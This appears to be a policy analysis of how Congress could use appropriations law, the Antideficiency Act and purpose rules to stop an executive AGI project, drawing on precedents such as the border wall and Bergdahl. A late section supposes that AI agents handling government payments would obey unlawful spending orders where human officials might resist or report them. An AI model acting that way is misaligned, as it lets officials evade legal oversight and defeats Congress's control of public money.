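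An AGI rider should therefore describe an activity rather than name the project's director. Naming a company is less risky if Congress has a security reason for doing so. In 2018 a federal appeals court upheld a ban on government use of software from Kaspersky, a Russian company, because it found that Congress was protecting government networks, not punishing the firm.

A president is more likely to object that a rider takes away a power the Constitution gives to the president. In *Funding Restrictions and Separation of Powers* (2018), Zachary Price argues that Congress's control over such a power depends on whether the president needs resources to use it. A president can't command an army that Congress hasn't paid for, so Congress has almost complete freedom to refuse the money. Pardons and vetoes need little more than a signature, so in Price's account Congress can't use funding conditions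 to control them.

Under this theory, Congress has a strong legal basis for refusing to fund the training of an AGI model, because training needs billions of dollars. It would have a much weaker basis for a rider that withheld the project's money if the president fired its head of safety. Such a rider would use funding to control a dismissal, which requires no money, and the courts would probably be hostile to it after *Slaughter*.

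The executive branch has disregarded a funding limit it considered unconstitutional. In 2011 Congress barred NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from using funds to work bilaterally with China unless a later law specifically allowed it. That May the White House office took part in talks with Chinese officials in Washington anyway. The Justice Department advised that the ban was unconstitutional as applied to diplomacy, which it considers the president's exclusive responsibility.

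The department had a reasonable argument. Congress had already paid for the office and its staff, so the rider saved almost no money. Its main effect was to limit the president's control over which foreign government an adviser could talk to.

That October, GAO replied that the office had broken both the rider and the Antideficiency Act by spending about $3,500 on the talks. It declined to rule on the constitutional question, saying it had to presume that a law passed by Congress and signed by the president was valid unless a court said otherwise. No court settled the matter. The next year, Congress cut the office's budget by about a third.

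The same advice would do little to help a president pay for an AGI project, since building a data centre isn't diplomacy and costs far more than the $3,500 at issue. The advice could protect talks with China about AI safety from a broadly worded rider. The larger danger is the precedent, because the office disregarded the rider without waiting for a court. A president could do the same with a limit on AGI by calling the project an exercise of the commander in chief's powers.

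That claim would be strongest once the military was using the system in a war. Executive branch lawyers have long argued that Congress can decide which forces to pay for but can't direct them in battle. A ban on training the system would apply before then and looks much more like a refusal to buy a weapon.

Congress can also weaken a good limit by letting the wrong people lift it. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't give one house a veto over executive decisions, because only a new law can change people's legal rights and duties. The tax-filing ban in H.R. 8495 still requires the "prior approval" of several committees. The executive branch would probably treat that as a duty only to notify them.

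The Comptroller General raises a similar problem. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out executive functions. In the model clause, GAO only reports, and Congress then decides by passing a law.

### Where cut-offs worked

In June 1973 President Nixon vetoed a spending bill that would have immediately cut off money for bombing Cambodia, and the House failed to override him. Congress prepared to attach the ban to other funding that the government needed by 1 July. Nixon then accepted a cut-off date of 15 August, and the bombing stopped that day.

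The 1973 wording was broad, covering money "herein or heretofore appropriated" and anything that paid "directly or indirectly" for American combat in, over or off the shores of Cambodia, Laos and the two Vietnams. An earlier limit, enacted in January 1971, barred ground troops and military advisers from Cambodia but did not mention aircraft, and the bombing continued for more than two years.

After 18 American soldiers died in the battle in Mogadishu in October 1993, Congress barred spending on the military operation in Somalia after 31 March 1994, with exceptions such as protecting diplomats. The troops left on time, but President Clinton had already announced that date, so the law mostly held him to an existing promise.

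The Guantánamo transfer ban is better evidence, because President Obama opposed it throughout. Since January 2011, Congress has forbidden the use of Pentagon funds to move detainees from the prison into the United States. Obama had promised to close the prison, but he moved no detainees to the United States while the ban was in force.

Obama was less careful about a related limit. In 2014 the Pentagon sent five detainees to Qatar in exchange for an American soldier, Bowe Bergdahl, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required. GAO found that the Pentagon had broken the spending law and the Antideficiency Act.

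In each case Congress could easily see whether the president had complied, because bombing, troop deployments and the arrival of a Guantánamo prisoner in an American city are hard to hide. A training run can take place in a commercial data centre that looks the same from outside whatever the chips are doing, so enforcing a funding limit on an AGI project would depend much more on inspection.

### O'Keefe's proposal for approving each use

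O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes that Congress control how the government uses AI as well as how it builds it. Congress would list "Protected Use Cases", areas where abuse would be especially dangerous, such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country. It would then ban AI from those areas unless a law approved the particular system.

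To get approval, the president would send Congress a description of the system, its safeguards, its test results, and its intended users and uses. The two branches would negotiate, and Congress would vote on an ordinary bill. The law could require reports or set an end date, and could cancel the approval if any safeguard were broken. Officials and companies that knowingly broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties.

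O'Keefe compares this to Senate confirmation of senior officials. If an AI system can do the work of a whole department, its design matters at least as much as who heads the department. Congress can't predict every design choice, but judging one finished system is easier than writing rules for all possible ones.

One objection is that Congress is too gridlocked, and knows too little about AI, to oversee the project well. O'Keefe considers the concern reasonable but argues that automating the executive branch without stronger oversight would be disastrous. The remedy would be a Congressional AI Research Office with separate majority and minority staffs, some shared nonpartisan staff, and secure computers for examining classified systems.

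This is a better answer to the objection that Congress is uninformed than to the objection that it is gridlocked. O'Keefe concedes that more resources are "unlikely to wake Congress from its current slumber". Under the proposal, a gridlocked Congress would keep even useful and safe AI systems out of criminal investigations. Someone worried about abuse might accept that, but some of the harm would fall on crime victims.

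For an executive AGI project, the main weakness of O'Keefe's proposal is its exemption for testing and development. Congress would approve these in advance, with a generous budget, so that agencies have something specific to show it. A president could therefore finish building an AGI before the first vote. The project could also use the system to design its successor and call that development. O'Keefe says Congress would have to define "testing and development" carefully. A limit on training would cover the period before that first vote.

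### AI clauses in current laws and bills

The fiscal 2026 defence authorization law contains nearly two dozen AI provisions, but none of the main ones would stop an executive AGI project. Section 1535 creates a steering committee of senior Pentagon officials to prepare for AGI, with a report due to Congress by 31 January 2027. The law gives it no staff or budget of its own. According to Basumallik and colleagues, no public material showed whether the committee had been set up as of 30 June 2026.

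Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to assess its "major" AI systems by January 2028. The definition covers systems with at least 500 users a year and excludes those used only for research, development or testing, so an unfinished AGI would probably be exempt.

Other sections of the law do use money as leverage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Section 1508 bars the use of funds to change the powers of the head of Cyber Command. Section 1509 holds back money for a military command network until the defense secretary provides a framework to guide the investment. Section 1532 bans AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek and several others, though the secretary can grant waivers for research and some national security work.

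As of mid-October 2026, Congress had not finished the fiscal 2027 defense authorization bill. The full House had passed one version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). The committee's version would ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). It would also ban the use of AI to monitor or profile people in the United States, and lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment" (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying*, 2026).

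The committee largely followed the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a Senate bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Their bans restrict what "the Secretary" of defense may do, so they would not bind an AGI project at the Energy Department. The bans apply "except as may be provided in another statute", and the surveillance ban exempts activities that follow "applicable provisions of law". The bill requires a review before the Pentagon starts developing a system, but a Pentagon official carries it out. The bill also exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and the project's lawyers would say that this exemption covers a general-purpose AI.

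The House authorization bill is milder. It gives the Pentagon a year to update its autonomous weapons policy, according to Basumallik and colleagues. The House Armed Services Committee's draft also included a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying new models quickly.

According to *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27* (Insinna, 2026), H.R. 9495 would provide $1 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon drone effort. It would also let the defense secretary cut $1 billion across the department on the assumption that AI tools will save money. House Appropriations Committee Democrats object that the secretary could choose the cuts without consulting Congress.

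## Stopping spending that has no appropriation

The Antideficiency Act makes it illegal for federal officials to spend money that Congress hasn't provided. Congress passed the first part in 1870, after decades of complaints about such spending. In 1843, for example, a congressman protested that the Navy had received $1 million for certain work but hired enough men to use up $2 million. Congress then had to pay the men or take the blame for letting them go. GAO calls this a "coercive deficiency", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Shutdowns* (2026). A president could do the same with an AGI project by starting a data centre on one year's money and leaving Congress to pay to finish it or abandon it.

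### What the Act forbids

The Antideficiency Act bars officials from committing or spending more than the amount "available in an appropriation". If an appropriations law prohibits using its money for AGI training, the amount available for that purpose is zero, so even a $10 training contract breaks the Act, however much the account holds. GAO and the Justice Department agree on this.

The Justice Department and GAO disagree about whether spending violates the Antideficiency Act when the limit is in a different law from the money. The Justice Department looks only at the law that provided the money, while GAO counts a ban in any statute. The model clause in the previous section covers money from "this or any other Act". If an agency broke that clause with money left over from the 2025 tax law, the Justice Department would agree that the spending was illegal but not that it violated the Antideficiency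 Act, so the Act's penalties and reporting duty would not apply. Congress could probably fix this by adding a sentence that makes any breach of the clause a violation of the Act.

Officials also may not commit the government to pay "before an appropriation is made unless authorized by law". This rule is why agencies shut down when their funding lapses. Until 1980 they mostly kept working during a lapse and trusted Congress to pay later. That year the Comptroller General and the attorney general each concluded that the Act required agencies to stop. A later attorney general could try to loosen that reading for a project the president wanted to protect.

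Another rule bars agencies from accepting voluntary services. In 1884, temporary workers at the Indian Office, which had no money to pay them, asked Congress for their wages. Congress paid them but outlawed the practice. The ban covers only work for which someone might later claim payment, so an AI company might be able to lend engineers if it gave up any claim in advance, though gifts to the government have their own rules.

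Finally, an agency may not spend more than OMB has apportioned, even if Congress has appropriated more. The Export-Import Bank broke this rule in September 2019, when its board approved a $5 billion loan for a gas project in Mozambique. The bank had enough appropriated money, but OMB had not yet apportioned enough of it. This rule would do little to restrain a project the president favoured, because OMB works for the president.

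### A computing contract that outlasts its money

Suppose an agency has $6 billion for one fiscal year, enough to rent half a gigawatt at the prices assumed earlier, and signs a three-year contract for $18 billion. It breaks the Antideficiency Act on the day it signs, because the contract exceeds its appropriation by $12 billion. An archived GAO page, *Antideficiency Act Background*, compares an appropriation to money in the bank, which has to cover the full cost of any commitment, including payments due later.

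A careful lawyer would instead have the agency buy one year of computing with an option to renew, since an option doesn't commit the government until the agency uses it. But if the year ended, Congress had provided no more money, and the agency let the company keep running the chips for it, the government would owe about $16 million more each day with no appropriation to cover it.

The company might be willing to continue without pay. Supplying half a gigawatt of computing for three months would cost it about $1.5 billion, which a large cloud company could afford if it expected Congress to pay eventually. But work done in the expectation of later payment would be a voluntary service, which the Antideficiency Act forbids the agency to accept.

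The contract could also violate the Act if the agency promised to compensate the company for any harm the model caused. Such a promise would have no upper limit, so no ordinary appropriation could cover it. GAO has long treated open-ended promises like this as violations unless a statute allows them.

None of this would stop a project that still had lawful money from an earlier year. The Act lets work continue during a shutdown if a current appropriation covers it, and the executive branch can interpret broadly what an appropriation covers. In 2025, for example, the Pentagon paid troops from research money.

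### The officials who sign

The president can order a project to continue, but other people have to commit and pay the money. A budget official confirms that the account has enough, and a contracting officer signs the contract. When the bill arrives, a certifying officer certifies that the payment is legal, and a disbursing officer sends the money. Under a separate statute, certifying officers may have to repay an illegal payment themselves, and the monthly bill for half a gigawatt of computing capacity would be $500 million.

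An official who breaks the Antideficiency Act faces discipline, which can include suspension without pay or dismissal. One who breaks it knowingly and willfully can also be fined up to $5,000, imprisoned for up to two years, or both. But the Justice Department has apparently never prosecuted anyone under the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Shutdowns: Legal Causes in Brief* (2026). The Act applies to any "officer or employee" of the government, and it is doubtful whether that includes the president, so mainly subordinates risk these penalties.

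The agency's head must report a violation "immediately" to the president and Congress, with a copy to GAO. According to GAO's *Antideficiency Act* page, if GAO finds a violation and the agency doesn't report it, GAO tells Congress. GAO can't compel the agency to act. Agencies filed nine reports in fiscal 2025. The table shows four of them, from GAO's *Fiscal Year 2025 Antideficiency Act Reports Compilation* (2026).

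| Agency | What happened | Amount | Discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture Department | Spent money for seven years without asking OMB to apportion it | $951 million | None; the two officials responsible had left |
| Army National Guard | Overspent on bonuses after a tracking system failed | $102 million | A verbal warning for one official |
| Labor Department | Moved money to a training programme without notifying Congress | $498,095 | None; the department identified no one responsible |
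| National Science Foundation | Bought equipment for the director's office without notifying Congress | $38,667 | None reported |

The size of the penalty has little to do with the size of the violation. According to GAO, an employee of the Consumer Product Safety Commission was suspended for three days in an earlier case for sending six work emails while on furlough. Agencies also do not always report violations "immediately". The Labor Department reported its 2017 violation in October 2024, by which time an AGI project could have finished many training runs.

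Even so, the threat may work better than this record suggests. The American Action Forum, a think tank, found in an older primer that only eight employees had been suspended or removed since 2005, but argued that the mere possibility of prosecution improves compliance. It quoted a tax official who said of the Act, "we take it very seriously." This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody files a report when an official refuses to approve unlawful spending.

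The threat of prosecution would be much weaker for a project with the president's backing. The Justice Department decides whom to prosecute, and if it had advised that the spending was legal, prosecutors would struggle to show that an official knowingly broke the law. The president could also issue pardons. The next administration could still charge officials who had not been pardoned, within the usual five-year limit.

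### The exceptions

The main exceptions let an official commit the government to pay but don't provide the money, so the company still has to wait for an appropriation.

The best-known exception is for "emergencies involving the safety of human life or the protection of property". Congress attached it to the ban on voluntary services, but the executive branch also applies it to other spending, reasoning that an agency that may call in firefighters must also be able to provide water and fire engines. In 1990 Congress narrowed the exception by excluding the government's regular work unless stopping it would "imminently threaten" life or property. Congress can also widen the exception. For about six weeks in the winter of 1995–96, it treated every federal employee as an emergency worker, according to notes in the U.S. Code.

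The Justice Department applies two tests to a claimed emergency. The work must have a "reasonable and articulable connection" to protecting life or property, and it must be reasonably likely that delay would cause significant harm. Almost any AGI project could pass the first test, since its lawyers could point to AI-enabled attacks on hospitals or the power grid. The second is harder to pass for a project that is still training its model. A 100-day training run can't stop an attack expected next week, and a general race with China has no particular date on which delay becomes dangerous.

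The president would have a stronger case for running a finished model to block a cyberattack already under way. He would have an even stronger case for paying guards and engineers to keep thieves from copying the model while the project closed down. GAO already accepts that agencies can take on the costs of an orderly shutdown.

Officials may stretch the exception anyway. During the shutdown that began in December 2018, the Agriculture Department called employees back to its county offices, claiming they were protecting property. GAO found that the exception didn't apply, and the department finally reported a $53 million violation in January 2025.

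Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, expects emergency claims to become more common. Past emergencies eventually ended, but adversaries with AI could keep the country under constant threat. Courts usually defer to presidents who invoke national security, and the president's AI systems might decide what counts as an emergency. But the emergency exception applies only to the Antideficiency Act, so if Congress had separately banned the training run, the project's lawyers would need another reason to ignore the ban.

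Congress has also passed a few laws that let agencies sign contracts before it provides the money, a power known as contract authority. One of them, the Feed and Forage Act, lets the Pentagon contract for "clothing, subsistence, forage, fuel, quarters, transportation, or medical and hospital supplies", up to the needs of the current year. The list leaves out chips but includes fuel, so the Pentagon might try to use the act to buy gas for the generators at a military data centre. At $80 per megawatt-hour, half a gigawatt of power for a year would cost about $350 million. The act could keep a finished site running but wouldn't help much with building one.

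The phrase "authorized by law" can be read more broadly. GAO and the Justice Department both accept a statute that expressly allows spending before Congress appropriates the money, but the Justice Department also accepts authority that follows "by necessary implication" from an agency's duties. Congress funds Social Security benefits permanently but votes each year on the cost of administering them. In 1981 the attorney general reasoned that staff could work through a shutdown because the benefits would otherwise stop. The executive branch later extended this reasoning from one agency to another. In the shutdown that began in 2018, the National Archives published other agencies' rules, arguing that their authority to issue the rules implied its own authority to publish them, but GAO disagreed.

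Lawyers could make a similar argument for an AGI project. If Cyber Command had two-year money for defending networks and relied on the project's model, they could say that Congress must have meant the project to continue too. GAO would look for clear evidence that Congress intended this, whereas the Justice Department has tended to treat silence as permission. An express ban would defeat the argument, because an agency can't claim implied permission to do what Congress has forbidden. Congress would therefore be safer banning the project than leaving it unfunded.

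### Spending on the president's own authority

The Justice Department also counts the Constitution as a law that can authorise spending. It argues that the Act would be unconstitutional if it stopped the president from taking on the costs of constitutional functions such as issuing pardons or vetoing bills. The other branches make similar claims. House guidance lets members keep legislating during a shutdown, and in 1986 a federal appeals court held that a lack of money for jurors didn't allow courts to suspend civil jury trials for a significant time.

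J. Gregory Sidak made the broadest version of this argument in *The President's Power of the Purse* (1989). He argued that Congress can't keep the president from carrying out constitutional duties by refusing to pay for them, and that if Congress provides no money, the president may commit the Treasury to the minimum cost of performing them.

Abraham Lincoln spent money without an appropriation in 1861. After the attack on Fort Sumter that April, with Congress out of session until July, he had the Treasury advance $2 million to three private citizens in New York to pay for military needs. He used private citizens because he thought many of the government's own officials were disloyal. Congress later approved his military orders from that spring.

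Rozenshtein cites Lincoln's unauthorised spending as an example of a president claiming inherent power as commander in chief. But Lincoln told Congress in 1862 that some of his measures in the crisis had been "without any authority of law", though he said they had helped save the government.

That admission fits better with Kate Stith's argument in *Congress' Power of the Purse* (1988) that no public money may leave the Treasury without an appropriation, even for something the Constitution requires. If Congress refuses to fund such a duty, it may be violating the Constitution, but the president still can't take the money. Otherwise, the president would decide both what the Constitution requires and how much to spend on it.

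Stith has the stronger case on the text, because the Appropriations Clause contains no exception for the president. Sidak's theory is most persuasive when the duty is clear and costs almost nothing, as with a pardon. It is much less persuasive for an AGI project, because no clause of the Constitution requires the president to build one and billions of dollars would be hard to describe as a minimum.

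A president could reply that the commander in chief must defend the country and that only AGI can do it. But the Justice Department's own analysis draws on Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in the 1952 steel seizure case, where he wrote that a president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when the president acts against a statute. A president who paid for an AGI project after Congress had refused the money would have a much weaker claim than Lincoln, who acted while Congress was away and then asked for its approval.

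### The Bergdahl exchange

In practice, a constitutional argument can be enough to avoid the Act's penalties, even if no court accepts it. In 2014 the Obama administration exchanged five Guantánamo detainees for Bowe Bergdahl without giving Congress the required 30 days' notice. The exchange cost $988,400, according to KTOO's *U.S. Prisoner Swap For Bergdahl Broke The Law, GAO Says* (2014).

GAO's *Department of Defense* (2014) found a violation because the law prohibited this use of the money, so the Pentagon had no money available for it. GAO told the Pentagon to report the violation, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Obama broke the law in Bergdahl release deal, GAO report says*.

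The Spokesman-Review's *GAO lawyer* reported that the Pentagon insisted it had acted lawfully and said the Justice Department agreed. Obama had already argued, in a statement when he signed a defence bill, that the notice rule interfered with his powers as commander in chief. In September the House voted 249 to 163 to condemn the exchange, but nobody was prosecuted.

The administration had a sympathetic reason for acting quickly, since it was worried about Bergdahl's health. But the Justice Department, which would have had to prosecute the officials, had already approved what they did. Officials running an AGI project that the department had declared lawful would be in the same position.

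### If AI systems do the signing

The Act depends on people who would face consequences for breaking it. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* points out that human subordinates can resist an unlawful order and tell Congress or the press about it. They may fear prosecution under a later president or think the order is wrong, and the law gives them some protection if they refuse. AI agents doing the same work would, by default, have none of these reasons to resist and would probably be designed to obey.

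If AI agents took over payments, the Act would be much weaker. It applies to an "officer or employee", and an AI agent is neither. The government can't fine an agent or suspend it without pay. Prosecutors could charge the official who set it up, but they would have to prove that the official knowingly broke the law, which would be hard if the agent had approved thousands of bills the official never read.

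Software would probably also prevent many accidental violations. In one of the 2025 reports, a Pentagon payment office sent out about $373,000 in back pay for a veterans' agency before anyone had checked whether the account had enough money. A program that compared each payment with the balance would have caught this. But automation would probably make deliberate violations easier, and those are the main worry with an AGI project.

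Congress could require a named person to approve every payment for AI computing above a set amount. Rozenshtein warns that requirements for human involvement can become "mere rubber-stamping". The risk seems smaller here than in most government work, because half a gigawatt of computing capacity would produce only about a dozen bills a year, and one person could read them all. The threshold would have to apply to the combined payments to each company, or the agency could split a bill to stay below it. The law should also make the person who signs liable, and make officials who delegate approval to software responsible for what the software approves.

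Another remedy is to build payment systems that block unlawful payments. Checking that an account has enough money, and that OMB has released it, is mostly arithmetic. Checking the purpose of a payment is harder, because the system would need rules for whether training a general-purpose model counts as, say, fusion research, and for cases where GAO and the Justice Department disagree. If its designers followed the Justice Department's reading, it would approve payments that GAO considers illegal.

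Congress could require the system to hold any disputed payment until a senior official approved it in writing, with a copy to the appropriations committees. After *Bowsher*, Congress probably couldn't give GAO the final decision, but it could let GAO test the software and check whether the agency had changed it. Lawfare also raises the question of whether government AI systems could send congressional committees automatic updates in real time. For an AGI project, the committees could then learn of a large contract on the day the agency signed it.

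## Blocking the redirection of other funds

A president who can't get money for an AGI project might pay for it with money that Congress granted for something else. The Pentagon began fiscal 2026 with $382.4 billion that it had not yet committed but still lawfully could, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026). That is slightly more than the project would cost for a year in the high case. Congress had granted the money for purposes including research, ships, weapons and construction, so how much of it an AGI project could use depends on how strictly the law limits money to its original purpose.

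### The purpose statute

The purpose statute, which dates from 1809, allows agencies to apply appropriations "only to the objects for which the appropriations were made", unless another law provides otherwise. Few appropriations list everything they can pay for, so GAO applies a three-part necessary-expense test. The expense must have a "reasonable, logical relationship" to the appropriation's purpose, must not be prohibited by law, and must not be provided for by another appropriation.

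Agencies have a lot of freedom at the first step, where GAO asks only whether an expense is so weakly connected to the appropriation's purpose that it falls outside the agency's "legitimate range of discretion". An agency that trained a general-purpose model with a research appropriation would pass easily, because training a new model is research.

GAO's *Purpose Availability of Amounts Appropriated for Homeland Defense Radar-Hawaii* (2026) applies the test to a research programme. From fiscal 2018 to 2022, the documents accompanying the Pentagon's spending laws set aside research money for a missile defence radar in Hawaii. When that funding stopped, the Pentagon sent leftover radar panels to be modified for a new radar on Guam. Senate appropriators objected that this changed the purpose of the money and that the Pentagon should have formally notified Congress. GAO sided with the Pentagon,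 which had spent the Hawaii money on the Hawaii radar and paid for the modifications with money for Guam. GAO also found that the Hawaii amounts were legally binding in only three of the five years, because the spending laws made a project's amount binding only when Congress had provided more than the Pentagon requested.

An AGI project could get computing power in a similar way. An agency could buy chips to simulate weapons, decide that it no longer needed them, and hand them to the project. No money would move, so the rules on moving money wouldn't apply. The legal case was stronger for the Guam radar, because Congress had told the Pentagon to use existing programmes to speed it up. An agency that bought chips for one purpose while planning to use them for another would violate the purpose statute when it bought them. But that plan would be hard to prove, and repurposing a computer is much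 easier than rebuilding a radar panel.

### Transfers and reprogramming

The Pentagon's main transfer authority is in the fiscal 2026 defense appropriations law, which lets the defense secretary move up to $6 billion between accounts with OMB's approval. The ceiling was also $6 billion from fiscal 2022 to 2024 and rose to $8 billion in 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Here’s How the Pentagon Could Keep Paying Troops During the Shutdown*.

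$6 billion is 0.56% of the roughly $1.07 trillion that the Senate Appropriations Committee has proposed for defence in fiscal 2027. It would pay for a year of computing in the low case but only about 8% of a year's computing in the middle case.

The law also requires that a transfer pay for something more important than the original item, that it respond to "unforeseen military requirements", and that Congress has not denied money for the new item. If Congress refused a president's request for AGI money, the president could not lawfully use this authority. A president who never asked could argue that Congress had not denied the money, which gives the White House a reason to leave the project out of its budget request. The president would find it harder to argue that the project was unforeseen, because Congress has already told the Pentagon to set up a committee to prepare for AGI.

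Agencies can reprogram money within an account without special authority unless Congress has restricted this, as it has for defence. The 2026 law makes tables of project-level changes binding, and the Pentagon generally can't use its $6 billion transfer authority to move the procurement and research amounts in them. The Pentagon also had to send Congress a baseline report before it moved any of the year's money, unless the secretary certified an emergency. For larger shifts, it normally sends four committees a detailed request and waits for them to agree, although the law doesn't require their approval.

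The Pentagon moves some money under other provisions. In July 2026 it used a separate section of the law to move $23.8 million for intelligence, and stated that the action "does change the purpose for which the funds were originally appropriated" (Department of Defense, 2026). Another intelligence action, for $111.5 million, included a "new start", a programme that Congress had not previously funded, according to the Department of Defense. The Pentagon can also move cash between its operating accounts and its working capital funds, which sell supplies and services to military units. OpenOMB's *Department of Defense Working Capital Funds* records one such action, for $970 million.

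### The border wall

In February 2019, after a long shutdown, Congress gave the first Trump administration $1.375 billion for border fencing instead of the $5.7 billion the administration wanted. Trump signed the bill and declared a national emergency the same day. Congress voted twice that year to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed both resolutions and Congress failed to override the vetoes.

The Pentagon then used its general transfer authority to move $2.5 billion into its counter-drug account. That account could pay for the wall because a standing law lets the Pentagon build roads and fences for other agencies to block drug smuggling. It also took $3.6 billion from 127 military construction projects under a different statute. During a national emergency that requires the armed forces, this statute allows construction that Congress has not authorised, if the work is necessary to support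 the forces.

Environmental groups and several states sued. In *Sierra Club v. Trump* (2020), the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that the $2.5 billion transfer was illegal. The court reasoned that the need was not unforeseen, since the administration had wanted a wall for years, and that Congress had denied the money. GAO had concluded the opposite in 2019, reasoning that refusing some of the money that the Department of Homeland Security wanted was not the same as denying it to the Pentagon. The appeals court later ruled against the use of the construction money too.

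These rulings didn't stop the work. In July 2019 the Supreme Court had voted 5–4 to let the administration spend the transferred money while the case continued, saying the challengers probably had no right to sue over the transfer rule. Construction continued until President Biden halted it in January 2021. The Supreme Court then set aside the ruling on the transfer without deciding whether the transfer was legal. It also set aside an appeals court decision that had allowed part of the House's own lawsuit to proceed.

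An AGI project could finish five 100-day training runs in 18 months. If a court let the spending continue during a lawsuit, the project might finish its model before any final ruling.

The emergency construction power is now much less useful for this purpose. In the fiscal 2021 defence authorization law, Congress capped the total cost of projects inside the United States at $100 million during a national emergency. At the prices assumed earlier, that would pay for 0.2% of a one-gigawatt data centre.

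### Paying the troops from research accounts

When government funding lapsed on 1 October 2025, the accounts for military pay expired. The Pentagon still had two-year research money from a law passed in March, which had provided about $141 billion of it, according to Roll Call's *Trump directs Pentagon to shift funds to make payroll for troops* (2025). The Pentagon identified $8 billion of this money to cover the 15 October payroll and used $6.5 billion, according to Barchart, a financial markets site.

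In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-8*, Trump (2025) told the defense secretary to pay the troops from any funds still available that had a "reasonable, logical relationship" to military pay. Checking for such a relationship is the first step of GAO's test.

A senior official gave a fuller defence in Roll Call's *Trump's military pay move puts Congress in the back seat on spending*. The official argued that personnel's pay is related to research because research needs personnel, that Congress had always intended to keep the military funded, and that the money had to come from somewhere when the pay accounts were empty. The official also said that the commander in chief needed a working military to defend the country, and that the move didn't break the Antideficiency Act because the research accounts still had money in them.

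Money moved into an expired account can't pay for new commitments, so the administration did not rely on its transfer authority. Kogan (2025), in *How Trump Violated the Law to Pay the Military*, compares an appropriation to a credit card that works only in certain shops and until a certain date. The appropriation for military pay had expired, so the administration used research funds, which Kogan argues could not legally be spent on pay. Kogan, a former Democratic budget aide, warns that the administration's reasoning would make the amounts Congress sets for each programme optional.

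The Steady State's *When The Purse And The Sword Collide* concedes that research money might pay soldiers assigned to research projects, but argues that the plan failed the third step of GAO's test because Congress provides for military pay in other accounts. This seems right, for the same reason that an agency can't use a general account to add to a small line item.

The White House also cited earlier presidents who had spent first and asked Congress later. Kogan replies that most of these examples came before the Antideficiency Act, and that in three of the four that came after it, Congress later passed a law approving the spending. That suggests Congress thought the presidents had needed its approval.

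Bertuca's *White House raiding reconciliation funds and DOD weapons accounts to pay troops* (2025) reported that the administration planned to redirect another $5.3 billion for the payroll at the end of October, taking $1.4 billion from research, $1.4 billion from procurement and $2.5 billion from the 2025 reconciliation law. The procurement money would come from Navy shipbuilding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Troops Expected to Receive Next Paycheck Despite Shutdown* (2025).

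Two weeks earlier, the senior official had told Roll Call that the reconciliation money was off limits because it lasted five years and the Constitution limits army appropriations to two years. That limit refers only to armies, so a lawyer could perhaps defend using the money to pay sailors. But the administration's view of what the law allowed had clearly broadened as it needed more money.

The troops received their pay, and the shutdown ended on 12 November. Democracy Forward (2025), a legal advocacy group, raised the payments with GAO that December, but neither GAO nor a court appears to have ruled on them. Few politicians wanted to oppose paying soldiers. An AGI project would have less public sympathy but a better legal argument for using research accounts.

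### Accounts that could pay for AGI work without a transfer

Several existing accounts could lawfully pay for at least part of an AGI project. The Pentagon amounts are from the fiscal 2026 law, and the Energy Department amount is from the House's fiscal 2027 bill.

| Account | Amount | How long it lasts | What it could pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force research | $50.6bn | 2 years | Training, rented computing power, prototypes |
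| Defense-wide research | $35.2bn | 2 years | The same, plus "advanced research projects" the secretary chooses |
| Navy, Army and Space Force research | $59.7bn | 2 years | Training, rented computing power, prototypes |
| Other Procurement, Air Force | $32.6bn | 3 years | Electronic and communications equipment |
| Procurement, Defense-Wide | $7.1bn | 3 years | Equipment for Pentagon agencies |
| Pentagon operation and maintenance | $294.4bn | Mostly 1 year | Cloud subscriptions, electricity, running a finished model |
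| Defense Production Act purchases | $0.3bn | No limit | Expanding suppliers' capacity |
| Energy Department Office of Science | $8.5bn | No limit | Supercomputers and scientific models |

The Pentagon's research accounts are the best fit for an AGI project. They cover "basic and applied scientific research, development, test and evaluation", including the lease of equipment, and renting chips to train a model easily fits that wording. The low case would use about 5% of the $145.9 billion that Congress gave the Pentagon for research and testing in 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* would raise the total to $203 billion, of which the low case would use less than 4%.

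A few provisions in the 2026 law would make it harder to redirect Pentagon funds to an AGI project. The Pentagon can't buy a supercomputer made outside the United States unless the secretary certifies that national security requires it and no American manufacturer can supply it. It could probably still rent a foreign-made machine from a cloud company, because the provision covers only purchases. The Pentagon can't normally use operating money to buy equipment that costs more than $350,000 per item, but a cloud subscription isn't an item of equipment. It also can't use research money to buy finished products for operational use. Once the military started using the model, the project would need a different account for that use, though research money could still pay for development and testing.

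The binding tables also protect projects whose funding Congress has changed. The middle case would take almost half of the 2026 research money, so the Pentagon would have to cancel or delay major weapons programmes, which contractors and members of Congress with factories in their districts would notice.

For a smaller project, broad accounts leave a larger gap in Congress's control than transfers do. A transfer has a dollar ceiling and requires the secretary to make certain findings and notify Congress. Work that already fits an account is limited mainly by the account's size and any restrictions Congress has put on individual projects. Spending from a broad account would also be harder to challenge in court. In the border wall case, the appeals court could apply specific words in the transfer law, such as "unforeseen" and "denied". A lump-sum appropriation for research may contain no similar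 terms.

Flexible contracts make the money easier to spend quickly. One type, called an other transaction agreement, covers research or a prototype and is exempt from most procurement rules. If the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can often move to production without a new competition. In June 2025 it awarded OpenAI such an agreement worth up to $200 million.

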